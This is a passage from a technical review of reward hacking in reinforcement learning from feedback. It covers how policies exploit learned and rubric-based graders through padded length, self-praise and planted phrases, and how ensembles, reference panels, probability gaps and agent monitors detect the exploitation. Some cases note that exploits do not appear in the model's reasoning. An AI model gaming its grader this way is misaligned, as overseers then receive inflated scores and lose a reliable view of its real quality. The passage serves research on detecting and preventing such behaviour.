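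Gains flattened after about three rounds. Wolf and colleagues observe that the improvements shrank along with the gap. A reward model that already ranks answers much like the gold model has fewer errors left to correct. Restarting the policy each round also limits how far it can improve. A third likely reason is that each round adds proportionally less data. If the peak score grows with √(ln M), as in the previous section's scaling law, it rises by about 5% when the number of comparisons goes from 1,000 to 2,000, then by 3% at 3,000 and 2% at 4,000. That law assumes comparisons from a fixed source, so these figures are only a rough guide.

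Some overoptimization remained after all four rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores, and these separated again at high KL divergence in every round. Two curves of average scores can therefore lie close together while the two scores still differ on the highest-scoring answers.

When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even with better, newly trained reward models. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to find better ones.

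Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots, a danger of repeated retraining that the simulation omits. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied both the labels and the reference score, so a fault in the labels could not show up as a gap between the learned reward and the reference score.

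### What a good correlation at the start guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this loss of accuracy in its definition of reward hacking. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

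They tested the definition in five environments. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward at the start, and unrestrained optimization pushed the true reward below its starting value. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The two were correlated under ordinary driving. The optimized policy stopped autonomous cars on the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

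Under this definition, a policy that doubles its true score and then loses half of the gain has overoptimized but has not hacked its reward, because it still scores higher than it did at the start. A proxy can meet the definition even if it misjudges behaviour that is rare under the starting policy, since such behaviour has almost no effect on r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that the correlation sets no limit on how bad the true reward can be for behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

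Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. With both gains measured in the starting policy's standard deviations:

gain in true score ≥ (1/r) × (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the starting policy. To compute it, one samples answers from the new policy, divides each answer's new probability by its old one, averages the ratios and subtracts 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the learned reward has risen by 1. At χ² = 1, the true score must have risen by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true score could have fallen.

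This guarantee soon stops being useful for a language model, because χ² is at least e^KL − 1, which exceeds 22,000 at a KL of 10 nats. Even with r = 0.9, the learned reward would then have to rise by about 65 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. To know whether the grader still works at a late checkpoint, a developer has to measure its agreement with the reference score again on that checkpoint's answers.

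### Measuring agreement on the current policy's answers

At each checkpoint, the developer draws several answers to every held-out prompt from the current policy and scores them with both the grader and the reference. Ackermann and colleagues define accuracy as the share of answer pairs, drawn from the policy for the same prompt, that the two scores rank in the same order. For the same purpose, the developer can compute the correlation between the two scores within each prompt and average it across prompts.

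When answers to different questions are pooled, learned reward can correlate strongly with true score even if the reward model ranks the answers to each question backwards. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true scores of 0.8 and 0.9 and learned rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, while two answers to a hard question have true scores of 0.1 and 0.2 and learned rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation over all four answers is 0.96 because the reward model gives higher rewards to the answers to the easy question. Group-relative training uses only the differences within a question, so it would make the worse answer to each question more likely.

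Measuring within prompts avoids that problem, but agreement still falls when the policy's answers become more similar in quality. Suppose the learned reward equals the true score plus independent noise with variance 0.25. If the true scores have variance V, the correlation between the two is √(V/(V + 0.25)). Training often shrinks V, since a policy that has stopped writing bad answers produces a narrower range of quality. If V falls from 1 to 0.25, the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.71, even though the learned reward's errors are the same size and the policy hasn't exploited them.

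The errors among the highest-rewarded answers help distinguish this case from exploitation. The table covers the 10% of answers with the highest learned reward and assumes normal distributions.

| | True scores have variance 1 | True scores have variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 85% | 75% |
| Average error, all answers | 0 | 0 |
| Average error, top tenth | +0.39 | +0.62 |
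| True score of top tenth, relative to the policy's average | +1.57 | +0.62 |

The error in the top tenth is positive in both columns because selecting answers with high reward also selects those overrated by chance. A positive error in the top tenth does not prove exploitation, even if it is growing. But the top tenth is still better than the policy's average answer, and errors independent of quality could not make it worse than average. If the highest-rewarded answers have below-average reference scores, by more than chance would explain, the errors are linked to quality and further training on this reward is likely to do harm.

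Exploitation can begin well before such a reversal. An earlier sign is a rise in the reward model's average error over all answers, measured from its starting value because the model's zero point is arbitrary. Independent noise in each answer's score doesn't change that average, so a rise means the policy has learned to write answers that the reward model overrates.

It then helps to check whether the errors tend in the same direction. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When an improvement made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. A policy can learn to exploit errors only if they follow a pattern, such as a consistent preference for length.

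### A gap that stayed flat for 100 steps

A reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes, at least in a short run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems, using a 26-billion-parameter grader to estimate the probability that each final answer was correct. They calibrated the grader on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it. The grader had no access to the answer key, but the researchers checked all 25,600 training samples against the key to get reference scores.

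Over 100 steps, the average learned reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy. Accuracy on MATH500, a held-out test, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. The average answer also grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. This is unlikely to be padding that exploits the reward model, because answers from the policy trained on the answer key grew almost as much, to 1,049 tokens.

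Agnihotri and Kapoor also avoid the problem of shrinking spread when they compare graders. They sort the groups of eight answers by how many are correct and measure how well each grader ranks the answers separately for each number, which holds the spread of true scores fixed. In groups with one correct answer, the grader ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. A second grader, built on the same underlying model but taking its probabilities directly from the next-token predictions, did so 52.3% of the time. Its gap was wider, at −0.09 to −0.13.

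The same grader showed a positive gap when the researchers trained a new policy on only the 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed. It estimated an average probability of 0.28 that an answer was correct, but only 17% of the answers were. Yet the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, answers did not grow longer, and accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.9 points. The researchers attribute the gap to the grader's calibration, which they had fitted to problems of mixed difficulty and which did not transfer to a set where most answers were wrong.

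This evidence comes from one run per reward, in mathematics only, by the company that built the grader. The grader was also about 15 times larger than the policy, which probably made it harder to exploit. 100 steps may be too few, since the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* improved until about step 240 before its reference score fell. The ranking figures cover the whole run, so a slow decline might not show up in them.

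### Warning signals that need no true score

All of these measurements need reference scores for fresh answers at every checkpoint. Training several reward models and checking where they disagree avoids the need for these scores. The training comparisons push the models towards similar scores on answers like those in the training data, but the models have to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, and each may do so differently.

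In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) penalized disagreement between reward models during optimization. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and another answer 2.5 each. The first answer ranks higher by the average (3 to 2.5), but the second ranks higher by the lowest score (2.5 to 2) and by the average minus half the variance (2.5 to 1).

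When a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, best-of-n still overoptimized against the average, but not against either of the cautious scores, even at n = 12,500. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

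These results support using disagreement between reward models to restrain training. They don't show how well disagreement works as a warning sign, because Coste and colleagues did not test whether it rises before the gold score falls. The two uses also conflict. A policy penalized for disagreement will tend towards answers that the reward models score similarly, including answers they all score too highly, so disagreement is then no longer very informative.

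The main objection to ensembles is that their members can share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members make similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in the final fine-tuning, but even they missed some hacks. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the policy converges on whatever bias the members share. For example, if five reward models all overrate long answers by two points, their average also overrates them by two points, and the error produces no disagreement among the models.

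Another signal comes from inside a single reward model, which converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, before computing a score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model whose representations keep mainly the information relevant to preferences. The researchers measured how far each answer's representation was from those of the starting model's answers, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the answers normally vary in each direction. Across many models and data sets, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked had much larger distances than the trained policy's normal answers.

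GPT-4 looked for common hacking patterns, so the result covers familiar exploits better than new ones. An unusually good answer may also lie far from anything the starting model wrote, so a large distance alone doesn't show that an answer is hacked. If the reward model gives a fabricated claim nearly the same representation as a true one, the fabricated answer will not stand out as an outlier.

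## Medical and scientific answers scored by weak and strong graders

Most of the reward models in the previous sections return one number per answer, which makes it hard to tell why a score is too high. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one question, makes this easier. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the learned reward is the weighted share of criteria met. That reward can be too high for two reasons. In grader error, the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In rubric error, the grader applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the rest of the answer is true. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two errors separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

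### One starting model, two graders

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run, in the other. The four runs otherwise used the same settings. Every 25 steps, the training grader and a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel used the same rubrics and weights as the grader, so any gap between the learned reward and the panel's score comes from disagreement over which criteria an answer meets.

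On the starting model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The two graders looked more alike when compared with medical experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria as passed or failed on answers from older GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying passes and identifying fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and the panel members scored 80 to 81. A developer who had only the expert comparison could easily have chosen GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper grader.

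### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measure what training adds by looking only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject. Suppose the grader newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1. The rate is 4/10, or 40%.

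| Grader and subject | Wrong credits before training, share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% | 4.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

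Under the weak grader, the learned reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Under the strong grader, the two scores stayed close together. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on the medical questions with the weak grader. They earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

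The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer merely implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of a specific claim. One criterion from the same rubric collection, reproduced in *Rubric Dropout*, requires both ends of an age range in a single sentence, with exact numbers and units. A grader makes the first type of mistake if it credits an answer that gives only the upper age. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training. These errors arose naturally, unlike the planted biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based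 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which the next section covers.

### Could constant noise produce the same rise?

The exploitation rate can rise even when the policy isn't learning to exploit the grader. Suppose that between one checkpoint and the next, the grader gives 40 false new credits by chance, while the policy learns to meet 60 other criteria. The rate is 40%. Later in training, the policy learns more slowly and meets only 20 new criteria between checkpoints, while the grader still gives 40 false new credits. The rate is now 67%, although the grader is no worse and the policy has exploited nothing. New credits also continue after learning stops, because a criterion that the grader credits at step 100, rejects at step 125 and credits again at step 150 counts as new at step 150.

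Several other results in the study count against this reading, most directly the continued rise in learned reward. On the starting model's medical answers, which met about 29% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited roughly 77% of the criteria the panel considered met and 15% of those it considered unmet. If those error rates had stayed fixed, a policy that meets a share p of the criteria would earn about 0.15 + 0.62p, and its learned reward would stop rising whenever p did. In both weak-grader runs, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training, but the learned reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* similarly argues that a constant bias in either judge can't make the reference score fall while the learned reward rises. That argument doesn't cover a reference judge whose errors change with the policy.

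The number of false credits also grew, but the noise explanation holds only if that number stays constant. Under the strong grader, the rate of false credits stayed flat even though progress slowed sharply. On HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the strong-grader policy gained 8.9 points in its first 200 steps and 1.3 in the next 250. If real progress falls to a quarter while false credits continue at the same pace, a rate of 15% should climb above 40%, but the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

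The policy trained with the weak grader also declined on HealthBench, which used different questions and a different judge, GPT-4.1. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain according to the researchers' checkpoint scores, though their text says 25%. A fall of 1.5 points on 1,000 questions is small, particularly when measured from the highest of ten scores. The difference between the two runs at step 450 is firmer evidence, with the policy trained with the strong grader scoring 31.6%, almost four points higher.

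The rise is therefore probably exploitation, at least in part, but ordinary grader error accounts for much of the rate's level. If the starting model's medical answers meet 29% of the criteria, GPT-OSS-120B's error rates imply that it credits about 31%, and that about 16% of those credits are wrong. That is within the 15–21% measured during training. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 32% wrong credits before training, not far below the first measured rate of 39%. A developer who uses this measure should compare it with the share of wrong credits on the starting model's answers, not with zero, and should plot the number of false new credits alongside the rate.

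### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Panel scores require calls to three expensive models at every checkpoint. As a cheaper alternative, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. At each checkpoint they give the policy the rubric along with the question and have it write ten answers. They then compute how probable the same policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

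self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it. The gap is −0.3, so seeing the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as likely (e^0.3). If training brings the gap to −0.1, the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it. The gap is negative on average, and values nearer zero are better.

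The rubric-guided answers did not get worse during training. If they had, this would be a poor measure, because the policy could get closer to them without improving. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel gave rubric-guided answers 0.75 at the start and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards. When given the criteria, the starting model scored about twice as high as the trained policy ever did without them.

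In each of the four main runs, the self-internalization gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate highly, so the gap's behaviour around the peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak grader it then levelled off or reversed, while the learned reward showed no corresponding change. The two peaks fell on the same step with the 14-billion-parameter policy and 75 steps apart with the 32-billion-parameter one. Some of these differences matter little because the panel's curve is so flat at the top. In the medical run, the panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350, so which checkpoint counts as the peak is largely a matter of chance.

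### Better by the rubric, worse without it

A developer looking at the medical run with the strong grader would have seen nothing wrong. The learned reward and the panel's score rose together, the exploitation rate stayed flat, the self-internalization gap kept shrinking, and the HealthBench score improved.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the final policy's answers with the starting model's on 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

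| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change on medical questions | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

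The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting. Content criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carry 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carry only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the penalizing criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones, though the share of claims that were false had no clear relation to how many content criteria an answer met.

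*Rubric Dropout* reproduces a rubric that shows how this happens. The question is at what age children typically suffer nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric's 16 criteria include a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical synonyms used at least twice each. Only two criteria favor a brief, focused answer, so even a perfectly accurate grader would push the policy towards a small essay.

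Model-written rubrics can have worse omissions. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, had a model write answers that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. In a third of the 12,147 successful exploits, the answer contained wrong content that no criterion penalized. Another third depended on the interpretation of a loosely worded criterion, which falls somewhere between grader error and rubric error.

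### References that share the rubric's blind spots

A stronger judge that uses the training rubric can reveal grader error but not rubric error, because it does not score anything the rubric omits. The self-internalization gap has the same limitation, since it measures how closely the policy approaches answers written to satisfy the rubric. A smaller gap between learned reward and reference score is therefore only weakly reassuring if both use the same rubric.

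HealthBench's own rubrics have a similar slant, with 76.1% of the weight on content that should be present, and longer answers tend to score higher. HealthBench Professional, its newer version for clinicians, corrects for this by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, according to Dai and colleagues. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a steeper correction for a harder subset of HealthBench, equal to 3.92 points per 500 characters. In the medical run with the strong grader, the average HealthBench answer grew by 1,377 characters while the score rose 9.6 points, from 21.2% to 30.8%. The milder correction would cut this gain to 5.6 points, and the steeper one would turn it into a loss of about one point. Nobody set either correction for the mix of questions used here, so neither result is the right one, but longer answers could account for most of the apparent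 improvement.

### How much depends on what the judges were told

The judges without a rubric still had instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These criteria are sensible for medical advice, but they also favour the starting model's shorter answers.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon repeated the comparison in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), using the same starting model, rubric collection and judge instructions but a different training grader. GPT-5.4 preferred the rubric-trained policy to the starting model on only 3.1% of medical questions and 38.6% of science questions. Some of the medical answers were plainly bad because the policy would finish an answer, sign off, and then answer the same question again, several times.

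In the same study, switching to a second set of instructions raised the win rate on medical questions from 14.3% to 65.2% for another of Ryu and colleagues' trained policies, and from 20.7% to 88.6% for a third. They did not retest the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward. In the strong-grader medical run, the trained policy won at most 21.6% of the comparisons without a rubric, which is in the range where changing the instructions reversed the verdict elsewhere. The evidence best supports the conclusion that training made the answers more complete, much longer and more prone to contain errors. Whether the answers are worse overall depends on how a reader weighs these changes.

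Ryu and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause than Mahmoud and colleagues, who had only correlations between the rubrics' slant and the decline. They kept the training grader but changed the reward to combine the rubric score with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. The combined reward is high only if both parts are high. The policy's win rate rose from 3.1% to 68.0%, its answers shrank from 9,195 to 3,533 characters, and the share of the rubric it met fell only slightly, from 35.7% to 32.5%. With the second set of instructions, its win rate was 84.8%. Adding two general criteria to each rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, barely helped (a 4.3% win rate), presumably because they carried too little weight among the many others.

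### One run each, and no human readers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy for each combination of subject and grader, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. Similar results at three model sizes and in Ryu and colleagues' work make it less likely that the findings are due to chance, but the exact steps and percentages could easily differ in another run.

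All the judges are language models. The researchers call the exploitation rate a lower bound because a criterion counts only if the whole panel rejects it. That would be true if unanimous rejections were always right, but the panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of about 80 when compared with medical experts' ratings, so some of the counted exploitation may be the panel's mistake. The experts rated answers from GPT-4 models, which are much less strange than the answers a policy writes after 450 steps of training. Nobody has checked the panel against people on those late answers.

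Human readers did judge the outcome in a study of research plans, and the result was more favourable. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as the grader. The grader credited a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan followed each of seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. A plan over 750 words lost a full point, the most any plan could earn. The weak grader's score kept rising, but around step 120 the score from a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, began to diverge from it. The researchers kept the checkpoint from step 100, and machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the starting model's in 70% of comparisons.

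That study differs from the medical runs in too many ways to show whether the length limit, the guidelines or the early stop explains the different result. On feasibility, though, the experts preferred the trained model's plans in only 36.4% of comparisons, because of unnecessary steps and complexity. During training, the weak grader's scores for cost and effort had improved steadily, while the stronger judge's scores, based on the same guidelines, had declined.

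## Dating and predicting the start of exploitation

In the medical run with the weak grader, the exploitation rate was already 39% when first measured, so researchers cannot identify the exact step at which exploitation began. They can date the start more precisely if they plant the fault in the grader themselves.

### A planted bonus

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a test environment called CHERRL. One language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 against its rubric, which gives the clean score. A second model checks only for one planted feature, such as self-praise, and an answer that has it gets a bonus of 0.5. The policy trains on the sum, so an answer with a clean score of 0.6 that ends with self-praise earns 1.1.

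Subtracting the clean score from the learned reward leaves only the bonus, so the average gap at any step is 0.5 times the share of answers with the feature. A gap of 0.1 means 20% of answers have it. Errors in the clean score cancel out of this calculation, but they do affect the clean curve. When two of the researchers rescored answers by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. The gap doesn't measure harm, since an excellent answer with the feature adds as much to it as a bad one.

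The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. They did four runs on each data set, each run with one planted feature: certain words or phrases, a warm closing, self-praise, or a fixed three-part format.

### A rule for the onset

CHERRL's onset rule combines two signals, each averaged over five neighbouring steps: the gap, and the share of high-scoring answers (those with a learned reward of at least 0.99) that contain the feature according to a text search. For each pair of thresholds, the rule dates the onset to the first step at which both signals reach them. The researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 dates per run. They took the most frequent date as the onset and the earliest and latest as the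 ends of an interval around it.

The second signal is easier to satisfy than it looks, because an answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99. Suppose 5% of answers have the feature and, with or without it, 40% of answers reach 0.49 and 5% reach 0.99. Then 2% of all answers are high-scoring with the feature and 4.75% are high-scoring without it. The feature therefore appears in about 30% of high-scoring answers, though only 5% of all answers have it. The gap thresholds require 16% to 24% of all answers to have the feature, so they may mostly determine the estimated start date.

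Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Data set and planted feature | Onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

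The choice of threshold matters most when a feature spreads slowly. On HealthBench, the planted phrase went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, so any reasonable threshold gives nearly the same date. The three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The researchers attribute the slower spread to the format's difficulty. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%.

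The two runs without exploitation were the warm closing on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that both features are so rare in those settings that the policy would have needed much longer to find them.

### Why some features spread early

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. The researchers computed it from answers in the first 60 steps and counted an answer as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5. A value above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers. Suppose 20% of successful answers (odds of 0.25) and 30% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.43) contain self-praise. The odds ratio is then 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58.

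Features with higher odds ratios generally had earlier onsets. A likely mechanism is that training on the clean score also spreads traits that happen to accompany good answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, although it earned no reward itself, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A trait can't spread unless some answers already show it.

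Six runs are weak evidence for a general rule. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Both late runs with low odds ratios also involve the same feature, self-praise.

The pattern is less consistent in runs with other bonus sizes. The researchers say it held for bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, but their figures for the two features they retested don't support this. At 0.3, the three-part format had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench phrase (0.88 against 0.79) and a much later onset (316 against 133). The same reversal occurred at 1.0.

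The odds ratio also seems too weak to explain such large differences in timing. If half the answers without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of those with it do. If self-praise therefore lowers the clean score by 0.15, an answer still gains 0.35 from the 0.5 bonus, 30% less than the full amount. Cutting the bonus for the HealthBench phrase by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3, delayed the point at which the phrase reached 20% prevalence from step 93 to step 139. A smaller reduction can hardly explain why self-praise on the same data set began around step 460.

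How common a feature is at the start may explain more of the difference. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this directly. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
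|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

For the two most common words, the odds of appearing in a story grew by about 25% per step. The average growth was 13% to 14% for "ocean" and "copper" and about 6% for "Tuesday". With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would at first appear in only one step out of five, and training can't reinforce a word that no story contains. The frequencies of the rare words are rough. All the figures are multiples of 1/640, so the three rarest words probably appeared one, two and three times in a sample of 640 stories.

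The difficulty of the legitimate task also changed the timing. In other runs, Prime Intellect openly rewarded the model for following formatting rules in short texts and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any open reward, half its answers contained the word by step 38. It almost never satisfied them all, so usually only the hidden reward distinguished one answer from another. When the model earned partial credit on seven rules, which it could gradually learn to satisfy, it took 77 steps for half the answers to contain the word.

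These experiments suggest that a rare exploit spreads slowly, not that it is harmless. CHERRL's two quiet runs may have ended before an exploit could spread. Nobody has separated the effects of starting frequency, odds ratio and bonus size in the CHERRL runs. The framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) could help because it measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

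### Damage that a general benchmark missed

Exploitation in CHERRL made the model worse at following instructions, but some tests hardly showed the decline. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the starting model scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct without a planted bonus raised the score to 33.3, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising model scored highest, at 10.5, ahead of the starting model (10.3) and the model trained without the bonus (8.5).

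The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the planted preferences. The benchmark may also be a poor test of this training, since scores on it fell even in the clean run.

On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and the cleanly trained one 47.4. The policies that exploited the phrase and the warm closing scored 44.4 and 43.2, respectively. A developer who compared them only with the starting model would have seen a small improvement, although exploitation had prevented most of the gain that clean training achieved. The policy that exploited self-praise scored 36.1, below the starting model.

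### Dating the onset from a training log

CHERRL also tested whether an AI agent could date the onset without the clean scores. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-plus, had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and visible scores at each step. It could read samples, count phrases and run its own analyses. In its more successful searches, it compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, and then narrowed down the steps at which it became common.

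The agent dated all six onsets. Four of its dates fell within the reference intervals, and the other two were five and six steps early. Its largest error relative to the main reference date was 82 steps, for the slowly spreading format, where the interval spans more than 140 steps. Given the same log, general coding agents based on Claude models also raised an alarm in all six runs but dated the onsets less accurately.

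Simpler monitors did much worse. They judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time, with three answers from each, and missed the exploitation in all three HealthBench runs. Access to the visible scores didn't help. A warm closing looks normal in a single medical answer, and a reader notices the problem only when nearly every answer has one. These monitors could also read the policy's reasoning, but early exploits may not show up there. In a fine-tuning experiment by the research group EleutherAI, 35 of 56 exploits at an early checkpoint had no exploit-related words in the reasoning.

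The agent also read far more of the log than the simple monitors did, using about 1.7 million tokens per run against their 0.1 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of looking across steps. An agent run still cost only about five cents.

The planted bonus probably made the agent's task easier than a natural fault would have. Only answers with the feature can score above 1, and they can reach 1.5, so reading the highest-scoring answers would reveal the shortcut once it had appeared often enough. The agent still sometimes gave the right date for the wrong reason. For example, it attributed the onset of the HealthBench phrase to longer answers, though it cited the phrase as evidence.

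All six runs in the test contained exploitation, so an agent that always raised an alarm would have missed nothing. The researchers didn't include the two quiet runs or any clean ones, so the false alarm rate is unknown. An agent also can't always make up for missing reference scores, because a training log alone may not reveal exploitation, as a later section explains.

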